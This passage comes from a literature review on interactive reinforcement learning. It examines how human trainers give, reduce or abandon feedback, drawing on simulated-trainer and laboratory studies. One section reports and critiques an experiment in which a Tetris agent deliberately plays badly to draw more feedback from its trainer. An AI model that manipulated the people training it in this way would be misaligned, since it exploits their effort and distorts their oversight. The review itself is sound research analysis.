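Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to model a more realistic trainer in *DQN-TAMER*. Their simulated trainer gives only +1 or −1, often responds late, misses some actions and stops for good at a set time. Of its responses, 30% arrive at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The learning algorithms treat all three delays as equally likely, because a designer wouldn't know the true figures.

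The researchers used two small simulated tasks. In the maze, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid starts five squares from its goal, loses 0.01 per step and gains 1 on arrival. In the taxi task, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid must collect a passenger and then drive to a destination. It loses 1 per step, gains 20 for a correct drop-off and loses 10 for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place. The simulated trainer gives positive feedback for any move that shortens the distance to the current target and negative feedback for all other moves, including those needed to get round a wall.

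Arakawa and colleagues compared four algorithms. DQN, a standard method that uses neural networks, learns only from the task's own reward. A second version adds the trainer's feedback to that reward. Deep TAMER learns only from the feedback. DQN-TAMER makes two separate predictions, Q̂ for the long-term task reward and Ĥ for the feedback, and takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

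Both weights start at 1, but the algorithm multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so after 10,000 steps the trainer's influence has fallen to 37% of its initial strength.

In the maze, adding feedback to the reward beat plain DQN when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was infrequent.

In another test, the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, which the researchers attribute to its having no other source of information. DQN-TAMER kept improving because it had explored efficiently with the trainer's help and could now learn from the task's reward. In the maze and taxi tasks, it did better than both plain DQN, which had never used the feedback, and the version of DQN with added feedback, which now had only the task's reward.

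This result is encouraging for tasks that have such a reward. A household robot learning where a family keeps its mugs has none, so once its owner stopped responding, it would have little left to learn from, much like Deep TAMER.

### How often an agent needs feedback

For years, some researchers had found that more feedback was always better, and others that a moderate amount was best. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated arms of two robots, the small humanoid NAO and the industrial KUKA. Each arm had to reach a target zone using two, four or, for the KUKA only, seven joints. After each movement, a simulated teacher checked with a set probability whether the hand had moved away from the target. If it had, the arm undid the movement and tried another. The team trained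 20 agents at each of eleven probabilities from 0 to 0.99.

No single feedback frequency was best. With the four-jointed NAO arm, checking 99% of movements cut the failure rate early in training by about 50 percentage points compared with no feedback, but the best result these agents reached was about 3 points worse than without feedback. With the seven-jointed KUKA arm, agents with 99% checking had a failure rate about 81 points higher than agents without feedback when the fastest learners had reached 10%. The agents with 99% checking later caught up and finished slightly ahead of those without feedback, but checking half of the movements gave the best final result.

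Harnack and colleagues suggest that too much early help makes the task too easy. A teacher that reverses nearly every mistake keeps the arm out of awkward positions, so the arm hasn't learned to get out of them when it has to work alone in the test.

They also tried changing the feedback frequency during training. A two-jointed KUKA arm began with no feedback, and the frequency was then raised to 50% and later to 99%. The arm's performance dipped briefly at the changes, but over the whole of training it did better than agents with a fixed frequency. As a rule of thumb, they recommend frequent feedback late in training. That may be hard to get from people, whose feedback often declines as training goes on.

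The simulated teachers also gave far more feedback than a person could. Some of the seven-jointed agents reached their first plateau after about two million steps. With a 50% chance of a check at each step, they had received about a million judgements by then. A person making one judgement per second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to give that many.

### Teachers who change, tire or contradict themselves

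People's answers change over time, which a fixed error rate does not capture. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined the scores human evaluators gave to agents as the agents learned. In tasks that needed longer planning and exploration, evaluators scored similar behaviour differently at different times. The researchers think people reward effort alone at first and expect results later.

People's preferences can also change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proves that an agent then needs feedback after it has acted. Suppose a robot puts away one mug a day for 100 days, and on a random day its owner starts wanting the mugs on a shelf instead of in the cupboard. Nothing in the kitchen shows the change. Without feedback, the robot's best plan is to switch to the shelf halfway through, and on average it will put the mug in the wrong place about 25 times. If she corrects its first mistake,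 it makes only one. The proof assumes that she does, and if she has stopped correcting the robot, it will again make about 25 mistakes on average.

Tiredness is harder to simulate. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a paper on data labelling rather than reinforcement learning, simulates two working days in which annotators' moods vary and their fatigue rises each time they pass a certain number of labels. This is closer to real work than a constant error rate, but the designers still had to decide how fatigue affects answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three real annotators, who increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although the trend was weak for one annotator. Random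 mistakes like those in *B-Pref* wouldn't lengthen the runs, so an algorithm that copes with random mistakes may still fail with someone who repeats answers without reading the questions.

Some researchers take the inconsistency from real people instead of programming it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, enough time for a robot to make many decisions.

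Zhang and colleagues' method estimates the whole range of returns an action might bring and favours actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. If one movement earns 10 or −1 with equal probability and another always earns 4, the first has the higher average (4.5), but the method ranks the second higher. They report a 22% higher success rate than an earlier method that treats each intervention as precise.

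When there are several trainers, the method in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates each one's reliability as answers arrive, whereas the algorithm it builds on needs to know it in advance. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), teachers take turns, so each one's understanding of the learner goes out of date while another is teaching. The learner corrects this by showing the returning teacher an example of what it now believes. In a study, 101 people alternated with a simulated co-teacher. Examples aimed at the teacher's misunderstanding improved the final result more than examples that summarised the learner's beliefs, but the participants' own teaching was not significantly more effective with them.

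### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can simulate a user who writes messages, which a reward function can't do, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), the same assistant helped simulated users cook in 90 episodes. It succeeded in time in 28.9% of them when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, and in 2.2% when Qwen3.8-27B did.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing quality checks catch bad simulated users. The researchers introduced ten faults, such as stopping too early or approving broken work. Three published sets of checks each caught five or six. Their combined scores even favoured simulated users who approved broken work. This fault is serious in a study of feedback because the approval looks like satisfaction. The researchers' own checks caught all ten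 faults. When they applied these checks to six simulators, none came first on every level of the evaluation.

How long people keep taking part is also difficult to simulate. Zhou and colleagues capped every simulated session at 30 user messages, but about a tenth of the longer real projects they drew on had 65 or more.

*TellOnce* (2026) tests whether a simulated user corrects an agent when a real user would. Its data cover five AI researchers working with coding agents, with 357 moments when they corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when they didn't. At the moments of correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time. This is useful evidence about single moments, but the two kinds of moment were selected in nearly equal numbers, so the test can't show whether a simulated user would correct an agent as often as a person over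 a week, or give up at the same point.

A simulated person can also supply the reward. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to behave like a chess student and used it to train a tutor. Human experts rated this tutor higher than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) instead used language models as teachers and gave them the same teaching problems as human participants. Neither the people nor the models found out whether their teaching had worked, so the experiment couldn't show how teachers react when their teaching has no effect.

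### How many algorithms meet people

Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of preference-based learning published from 2012 to 2024. They report that fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and that only 41% of those included non-experts. Their list marks 22 studies as having participants other than the authors and 23 as having none, but one paper appears in both groups, so the share is either half or slightly less. Among the 18 entries that state the number of participants, the median is 19. The review excludes research on language models, purely theoretical work and preprints that had not appeared elsewhere.

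Testing with people matters because an algorithm can score differently with human answers than with simulated ones. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm averaged 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets, but on one walking task its score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the algorithms tested did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones. A ranking of algorithms based on simulated answers may therefore not hold with human answers.

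The gap between simulated and human teachers can also be small. Kharyal and colleagues found that R4 did nearly as well with ratings from eight people as with simulated ratings, even though the participants used between 4 and 12 grades and often graded equally successful behaviour differently. Another approach is to train people to answer more like the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants to judge a clip by its regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. The resulting reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from a control group. However, this training adds to the burden on the people giving feedback because it takes time.

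Even these human tests reveal little about participation, because the researchers usually fix the number of answers in advance. To save their participants' time, Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that needed few comparisons.

### What a simulated teacher can settle

Simulation works well for measuring how much feedback an algorithm needs. Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, labels a stock of random behaviour as worthless before training begins, so the teacher doesn't have to. In simulated walking and running tasks, it needed as few as 60 ratings to match an agent trained on the true reward. A designer can reasonably conclude that SDP would take a person less effort than a method that needs hundreds of ratings to do as well.

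Simulation can also show how an algorithm performs after feedback stops, and a designer could test this more thoroughly than Arakawa and colleagues did. Their trainer left after 30 episodes, however well the agent was doing. Other simulated trainers could leave after 20 good moves in a row (satisfaction), after 300 responses (fatigue) or after ten corrections that changed nothing (futility). A trainer that left out of satisfaction would leave behind a fairly competent agent, while one that left out of futility would stop training the agents that had learned least from feedback and would need it most.

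Running an algorithm against all three would show which kind of departure it can handle, but not how many real trainers leave for each reason or whether they would give 300 responses at all. The designer has to put those numbers into the program and can get them only by observing people.

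## Laboratory studies of how much feedback people give

Human trainers do not follow the rules that designers write for simulated trainers. They praise more than they criticise, and they use the reward button to send messages that the algorithm can't interpret. Changing the wording of the instructions or adding a bar graph beside the game can also change how much feedback they give.

### What people do with a reward button

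In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They chose when to stop and were paid between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

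On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the agent's improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate Sophie as they would a human pupil. They also suggest that people may have stopped using punishment because it produced no immediate reaction and Sophie seemed to ignore it. If so, designers can't assume that less criticism means the agent is making fewer mistakes.

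Participants could also attach a reward to one object by clicking on it. The instructions described this as feedback about the object, but many people used it to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on the shelf, so the reward could only mean "use this". The algorithm counted these rewards as feedback on whatever Sophie had just done.

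Feedback rose during training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to tail off, as it did with the chat-room program Cobot. Over a whole session, people gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio climbed through the first three quarters of training, when many trainers were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond at once.

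Use of the object rewards fell during the same sessions. The software treated them like ordinary rewards, so clicking on the bowl had no extra effect, and many people who tried it early on had stopped by the last quarter. Many told the researchers that object rewards "did not seem to be working". This is the clearest sign in any of the laboratory studies that people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect, because the same people were giving more feedback of one kind and less of another, whereas general tiredness should have reduced both.

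The study is small, and Thomaz and colleagues show these trends for each person without a statistical test. Some participants said they had never understood what the object rewards were for. Aiming at an object also takes a little more care than clicking anywhere, so tiredness might affect object rewards first. The reported rise leaves out the final quarter, when satisfied trainers would have been most likely to stop.

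### Teaching and critiquing

If people give more feedback when they think it works, those who think it has no effect should give less. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested something close to this with students who watched a TAMER agent play Tetris. One group of 27 knew that the agent was learning from their key presses. Another 30 thought they were critiquing a recording of an agent that had learned earlier, although the agent was learning from them too.

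The researchers disagreed about how much feedback the teachers would give. The main prediction was that the teachers would give much less once the agent played reasonably well, so the supposed critics would give more than the teachers and perhaps train better agents. The rival prediction was that the teachers would pay closer attention and give more feedback.

Over 720 moves, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A study can miss a real difference because it has too few participants, so Knox and colleagues also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for the agents' performance, both in favour of no difference. If a difference and no difference were equally likely beforehand, a factor of 4.67 puts the probability of no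 difference at 4.67 ÷ 5.67, or 82%. Both factors depend on which sizes of difference the researchers assumed were plausible, but they used a standard setting for this assumption.

The critics believed that their key presses could not affect the game in front of them, yet they pressed as often as the teachers. The laboratory setting probably explains this. Participants were following instructions to press one key if the agent had made a good move and another if it had made a bad one, and they could also assume that somebody wanted their critique. A robot's owner at home has no experimenter to oblige, so a sense of futility could still be a major cause of falling feedback there.

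Knox and colleagues' next experiment shows how much instructions affect the amount of feedback people give. They thought the students had given feedback very often, so they changed the instructions to say "If you feel it is necessary". Teachers of an otherwise identical agent then gave less feedback than before. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, but the difference is still a reason for caution about applying a laboratory feedback rate to a product.

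### Evaluating or advising

The form of the feedback may also affect how much people give. Bignold and colleagues asked 20 students to train an agent in Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, after explaining the best strategy, which is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel. Ten students could rate the agent's last action yes or no, and the other ten could recommend left or right for the next one. Each had about half a second per step to respond.

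Advisers responded on more than twice as many steps as evaluators (p = 0.037, the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of feedback had no effect). But both groups gave far less feedback than the 1,000 or so presses in Deep TAMER. Across both groups, people gave feedback on an average of 9.15 steps, which implies about six or fewer for evaluators and twelve or more for advisers.

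The share of steps on which people responded is a fairer measure. Advisers' share was almost twice as high, but the p-value was 0.11, and researchers usually call a difference significant only at 0.05 or less. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146 because they had so few participants, and that is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons, on how well the agent seemed to follow advice. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that advisers respond more often.

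Their abstract also reports that advisers were willing to help "for a longer time", but the results give little support for this because they include only numbers and shares of steps, not session lengths in minutes.

The difference in accuracy is much clearer. Advisers' responses were right about twice as often, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But advisers may not have been more careful, since delay could also explain the gap. If someone recommends "right" a step too late, accelerating right is probably still the best action, whereas if someone presses "no" a step too late, an untrained agent has probably switched to another action, and the "no" counts against that one, even if it is correct.

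Advisers might also have taken part more because the agent always carried out their recommendations, so they saw an effect at once. An evaluator's yes or no only changed the reward, and the researchers had deliberately made the agent a slow learner. Advisers did rate the agent as better at following advice. The experiment can't separate the appeal of giving advice from that of seeing it work. The difference matters to designers who want more participation, because if people mainly wanted to see an effect, a rating button with a visible response might work as well.

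Bignold and colleagues do not report how many students stopped because they thought the agent had learned and how many because they were tired. Most in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent. People gave advice most readily at positions and speeds the car reached only after it had learned to drive well, and these were often the last they commented on before stopping. This is weak evidence that they stopped because they were satisfied, since tired trainers would more likely have stopped giving advice earlier.

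### An agent that misbehaves for attention

A designer can also try to get the trainer to give more feedback. Teachers attend to disruptive children, and Knox and colleagues wondered whether trainers would likewise give more feedback to an agent that played badly when the feedback stopped, and whether the agent would learn more from it.

Their agent kept a running measure of how often the trainer responded. After each Tetris move, it updated two numbers:

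a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The measure is a ÷ b. It is 1 for someone who has responded to every move. One missed move lowers it to 0.2 and a second to 0.04, and a single response then raises it to about 0.81. The agent was therefore reacting almost entirely to the last move or two. As the measure fell, the agent became more likely to choose a placement it predicted the trainer would dislike, sometimes the worst available.

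Thirty students trained this reactive agent, and 19 trained a "greedy" one that always chose the placement it rated highest. To check whether the timing of the bad moves mattered, the researchers paired each of another 30 students with someone training the reactive agent. Each student in this third group trained an agent that played badly whenever the partner's feedback slowed, whatever the student did.

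In the main comparison, across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Greedy agents learned to play significantly better than either kind of misbehaving agent.

Knox and colleagues find an increase in feedback only when they restrict the analysis to successful trainers, whose agents could regularly clear more than ten lines per game, and leave out the early part of training. They reason that an agent can't visibly misbehave until it has learned to behave. Among these trainers, those with the reactive agent gave feedback more often than those with the greedy agent, with a p-value below 0.1 but not below 0.05. This evidence is much weaker than the researchers suggest in the paper's introduction and conclusion, where they write that the technique increases feedback.

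The restriction also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. It kept 16 trainers of the greedy agent but only ten in each of the other groups, partly because dropping a trainer meant also dropping their partner. People who taught an agent to play well despite its deliberate mistakes may have been unusually diligent from the start, and diligent people would give more feedback to any agent.

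The agents did not learn more even where their misbehaviour may have drawn more feedback. Knox and colleagues suspect that reactions to bad moves taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. Knox and colleagues add that an agent able to manipulate its trainer shouldn't necessarily do so, because giving extra feedback takes effort.

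The researchers excluded nine students for giving hardly any feedback and six for stopping before 800 moves. Of these 15, nine were in the third group, where the trainer had no influence on when the agent misbehaved, and four were in the group with the reactive agent. Trainers in the third group may have given up because they could not prevent the bad moves, but the numbers are far too small to establish this, and the researchers did not analyse them.

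### Showing trainers a score

An agent can instead give its trainer information. In their online study of engagement, Li and colleagues placed a bar graph above the Tetris board for some trainers. They recruited 70 people and analysed data from 51, who could train an agent as often as they liked over seven days. Sixteen saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, 19 saw how uncertain the agent was about its moves, and 16 saw no graph.

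The uncertainty display used a simple calculation. The software looked for the three positions most similar to the current one among those that had already received feedback, and combined their distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the current position:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. When the trainer gives feedback, the current position becomes its own nearest match, at distance 0, and U falls to 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2. Praise, criticism and a key pressed at random all lower the bar by the same amount.

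| | No graph | Progress display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training (no graph = 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Moves trained (no graph = 1) | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Feedback presses (no graph = 1) | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game, final agent | 926.5 | 1241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the number of presses, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase and so halve the p-value. With a two-sided test, the p-value for the progress display would rise from 0.03 to about 0.06, while the p-value for the uncertainty display would stay below 0.05. Neither difference in final scores was significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so the results do not establish the paper's claim that sharing performance improved the agents.

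The two displays look quite different when feedback is measured per move. People with the progress display gave 1.7 times as much feedback in total as people without a graph, but across 5.7 times as many moves, so they gave roughly 30% as much per move. With the uncertainty display, the rate per move was about 1.4 times as high as without a graph. These figures are rough because they are ratios of group averages. Still, a designer could report the progress display as a success or a failure, depending on whether participation means total feedback or the share of moves that get a response. People may be more comfortable watching for long stretches and making an occasional correction.

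Trainers who saw the uncertainty display were still giving feedback after 6,000 moves, although nearly all the improvement in the agents came in the first 600. They also gave feedback on a much wider range of positions than the others did. Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys to lower the uncertainty bar. To test whether this could explain the weaker agents, they added random feedback to the records of people who had seen no graph, marking a proportion of the moves those people had left unmarked. With 25% of such moves marked, the resulting agents played about as badly as those from the uncertainty group. For the period after the first 400 moves, marking 50% matched the uncertainty levels better. The simulation shows that distraction by the display is enough to explain the weaker agents, but it does not establish that distraction was the cause.

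Li and colleagues summarise the lesson with a management maxim, "you get what you measure". If a household robot displayed a bar for "situations I'm unsure about", its owner might press thumbs-up whichever cupboard the robot chose, just to lower the bar.

Comparison with other people can also motivate trainers. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) studied 85 Facebook users who trained Tetris agents. Users who saw a leaderboard ranking their agent against those of their friends and other users trained for longer, gave feedback on more moves and ended with better agents than those who did not. Some also received Facebook notifications about their position when they were away from the game. The notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, which suggests that a few people trained a great deal while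 the typical person trained less. The notifications did not improve the agents further.

People who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often trained for more moves, with correlations of 0.60 without notifications and 0.89 with them. Anyone who trains for longer has more chances to look at the leaderboard, so these correlations don't show that looking at it made people train more.

### Fifteen minutes in a museum

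The largest of these studies took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) published the first results in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*. The visitors were aged 6 to 72, and 352 were children. Up to four relatives or friends sat in the same room for 15 minutes, each training their own agent, and anyone could leave sooner.

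Every screen showed bars for the agent's past scores, so even the control group had a progress display. In the competitive version, a leaderboard also listed the scores of the others in the room. The researchers told about half of the participants that their facial expressions would help train the agent, although only the key presses did.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) analysed 498 of the visitors. The number of steps with feedback rose at the start and then fell steeply, with or without the leaderboard and with or without the facial instructions. People who thought their facial expressions counted as feedback pressed the keys about as often as those who didn't.

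The evidence that competition increased feedback is weak. The 2015 analysis found an increase among people who were not given the facial instructions (p = 0.05) and a smaller increase among people who were (p = 0.15). In the 2020 analysis, competing visitors tended to give more feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but the difference was not significant.

Competition seemed to improve learning, though this depends on the analysis. Direct comparisons of final scores in 2015 showed no significant benefit (p = 0.30 and 0.21). Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, used an analysis of variance, which considers several factors together, and found a significant benefit (p = 0.035), greatest among the best trainers. The 2020 paper sorts the agents by the highest game level they usually reached. That level is a result of the training, so comparing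 agents within a level doesn't fully isolate the effect of competition.

Feedback may have fallen because people got tired of pressing buttons, a concern that Li and colleagues raise when introducing their work. Visitors pressed the buttons many times in 15 minutes. The face data analysed were accompanied by 207,097 presses, or around 400 per person. Only 52% of the presses were positive, so visitors criticised almost as much as they praised.

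Satisfaction is not a clear explanation, at least judging by the game's score. The agents improved quickly and then got worse partway through training. The researchers observed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which completes a level and earns 100 points, and then moved on to harder behaviour such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earned no points, and to collect one Mario had to stop or turn back, which meant unlearning the running. A falling score is therefore consistent with a trainer who was pleased with progress on a new goal, or one who had tried to teach something harder and given up. It is also consistent with a trainer whose approval had become harder to earn, as MacGlashan and colleagues' work on policy-dependent feedback would suggest.

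One feature of the software could have helped to tell these apart. Trainers could press the space bar to switch learning off and watch the agent play. Leaving learning off is a much clearer sign that a trainer thinks the agent is good enough than merely no longer pressing keys.

Li and colleagues also filmed people's faces because people gave less feedback over time. They trained a neural network on the two seconds of video around each press to predict whether the press was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for the control group and 78% for people who were competing and thought their expressions counted. For the latter group, agents that learned from these predictions scored around 10, compared with around 20 for agents that learned from whether each press was actually positive or negative. In the other three groups, the predictions worked only a little better than random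 feedback.

Those results come from moments when people were pressing a key and so had an opinion about what Mario had just done. If a camera replaced the keys, the agent would also have to learn from the faces of people who had stopped pressing. Some of them were smiling at a sister's low score, and Li and colleagues note that a smile may have nothing to do with the agent.

### Whether trainers can tell that feedback helped

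Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, examined how well people judge the effect of their feedback. They analysed data from 280 paid online participants who corrected an agent in a small grid world. The agent earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, stepping into lava and each step taken.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked what it should have done differently. The software then searched a small set of ready-made policies and proposed the one that best matched all their corrections so far. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update might make the agent worse.

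One group saw the two policies play on the board its members had just corrected, a second on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison. It was told only that the agent had changed, and got the new policy automatically. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. The rest did not, so a sensible participant had real mistakes to catch.

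When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board they had corrected chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time and accepted the harmful update otherwise. With the high-contrast board, people chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. The errors may also arise partly because an update can help on one board and do harm elsewhere, so people could reasonably approve it based on the board they saw.

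People also rated the same-board comparison highest for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, at 5.06 compared with 4.55 for the high-contrast board. A company that wanted people to keep giving feedback might therefore choose this display because it makes them feel effective, even though it left them worse at noticing harm.

This study suggests that most people start out overconfident in their corrections. They would presumably have to see several fail before they came to think feedback was futile and gave less of it. Sessions took about 25 minutes. Solomon and colleagues do not report whether people who rejected an update gave fewer corrections in the next round, but they logged every correction and have made their data available, so another researcher could check.

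### Telling satisfaction, fatigue and futility apart

Thomaz and colleagues come closest to isolating one of the three explanations, futility. Their trainers dropped a useless kind of feedback while giving more of a useful kind, which supports futility as the reason they dropped the first. None of the experiments can show how much of a general decline in feedback comes from each of the three causes.

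Fatigue is the hardest to detect in these data, because none of the studies reports whether feedback recovered after a rest. Participants in Li and colleagues' Tetris study could return on seven different days, but the paper reports feedback by move, not by day, so its graph doesn't distinguish people who came back rested the next morning from those who trained without a break.

The game's score isn't enough to measure satisfaction, since some of the museum's visitors wanted the agent to collect mushrooms. Asking people at the end of a session why they stopped and what they thought the agent still did wrong would take a minute each.

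Testing whether futility reduces feedback requires an experiment in which two people see the same behaviour but only one of them influences it. Knox and colleagues' second experiment paired people this way to study bad moves, and the same pairing could be used to study learning. One person would train an agent while a partner, who believed she was training it, watched the same agent and pressed keys that had no effect. Both would see the same improvement over the same number of minutes, so satisfaction and fatigue should affect them about equally. If the partner's feedback fell faster, futility would be the likely reason. An ethics committee would need to approve the deception, and the researchers would need to explain it to the partner afterwards.

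An experiment on participation would also have to keep people who give almost no feedback or quit early, because they are part of the result. Researchers usually exclude them, which is sensible when studying how agents learn. Li and colleagues' Tetris study left out 19 of its 70 recruits, some because they registered but never began. Knox and colleagues excluded students who barely responded or stopped early, the museum study excluded a visitor who quit after five minutes, and Solomon and colleagues excluded anyone who gave no relevant corrections.

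## Measurements of the burden on users

Counting key presses shows how much feedback people give, but not how much effort it takes. Some researchers have measured that effort by timing people, giving them a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, or testing how quickly they react to something else while they teach. Most of these studies compare two or more ways of collecting feedback, so they can show which is less work. None followed people for more than a session or two.

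### Prompted and unprompted feedback

At the German Aerospace Center, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether it matters who initiates feedback. In the study, 44 people wearing virtual-reality headsets sorted crates at a workbench while a humanoid robot brought new crates and carried finished ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants rated the distance the robot kept by choosing thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a pop-up window. For 21 of them, the window opened after every third crate the robot took to the belt. The other 23 opened it themselves, whenever they liked, with a button on the controller.

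Prompted participants gave 9.22 responses on average, and unprompted ones gave 5.24. The researchers found no credible difference between the groups in NASA-TLX workload or in the time each response took. Their conclusion that prompts bring in more data without extra effort goes too far, because the likely range for the difference in workload runs from −0.78 to 0.48, apparently in standard deviations, so either group could have had a noticeably higher workload. If every response took equally long, prompted participants also spent 76% more time responding on average.

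The clearer result is that unprompted feedback appeared to track perceived safety better than prompted feedback did. Participants filled in a questionnaire after the session about how safe they had felt. In the unprompted group, people who had felt less safe had also given a smaller share of thumbs-ups, and one step up the safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. In the prompted group the two were almost unrelated, with one step multiplying the odds by only 1.07. This is good evidence, but less certain than the paper suggests, because the statistical model treats a person's five responses as independent when one person's responses tend to resemble each other.

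Coroiu and colleagues' estimates don't support their further claim that unprompted feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone had it kept going. Prompted participants gave slightly fewer thumbs-ups after the robot came closer to a collision and unprompted participants gave very slightly more, but neither trend is firm enough to rely on.

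The wording of the prompt, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", may have hidden some complaints. The robots stopped automatically whenever they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically sufficient, and a participant who found the robot unnerving could truthfully answer yes. The prompt also appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have made people more generous. The researchers acknowledge both problems. Since both groups saw the same question, the wording alone can't explain why 93% of prompted responses were positive and only 78% of unprompted ones, but the timing could explain more of the gap. A prompt straight after a close call might have drawn answers as informative as the unprompted ones.

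Four more people completed the experiment, but the researchers excluded them because they had given no feedback. That makes sense in a study of what feedback means, but these four are the people of most interest in a study of participation. The paper doesn't report which group they were in. If all four were unprompted, 15% of that group never opened the window and its average falls from 5.24 responses to about 4.5; if all four were prompted, that group's average falls from 9.22 to about 7.7. We also don't know whether they were content with the robot, too busy with the crates, or doubtful that a response would achieve anything. Such doubt would have been reasonable, because the robot followed a fixed navigation program and no response changed what it did.

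Sessions lasted 15 minutes at most. At the same rate, a worker on an eight-hour shift would get about 295 prompts. The participants worked for the institutes that ran the study, so they may have been more patient with the robot than a warehouse worker would be.

Small samples are common in this field. In the same paper, Coroiu and colleagues review 20 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of robots that learn from people's feedback. They describe ten as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger, and add that even the larger ones didn't represent the robots' intended users. They list eight studies that counted how much feedback people gave and only five that measured cognitive load, even though they included only studies that measured effects on the person as well as on the robot.

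#### A constant stream of questions

An agent that asks whenever it can may annoy people even if each question is easy. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) built a robot that could ask a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher requested one. Cakmak and Thomaz later reported that people do not enjoy a constant stream of questions, and other researchers found the same with recommendation systems.

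This kind of annoyance can have little effect on an overall workload score. NASA-TLX counts annoyance only under frustration, one of its six factors. If repeated questions raise someone's frustration by 30 points out of 100 and leave the other five factors unchanged, the unweighted average rises by only 5 points. A study of prompts should therefore report frustration separately, but Coroiu and colleagues do not.

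The order of questions may matter as well as their number. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that a robot which always asks the most informative question can make the teacher's job harder, causing people to slow down or make more errors. They propose a robot that also chooses questions by how they relate to the previous one. For example, a person who has just answered three questions about mugs can answer a fourth with less thought than a question about cutlery.

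#### Feedback on top of another job

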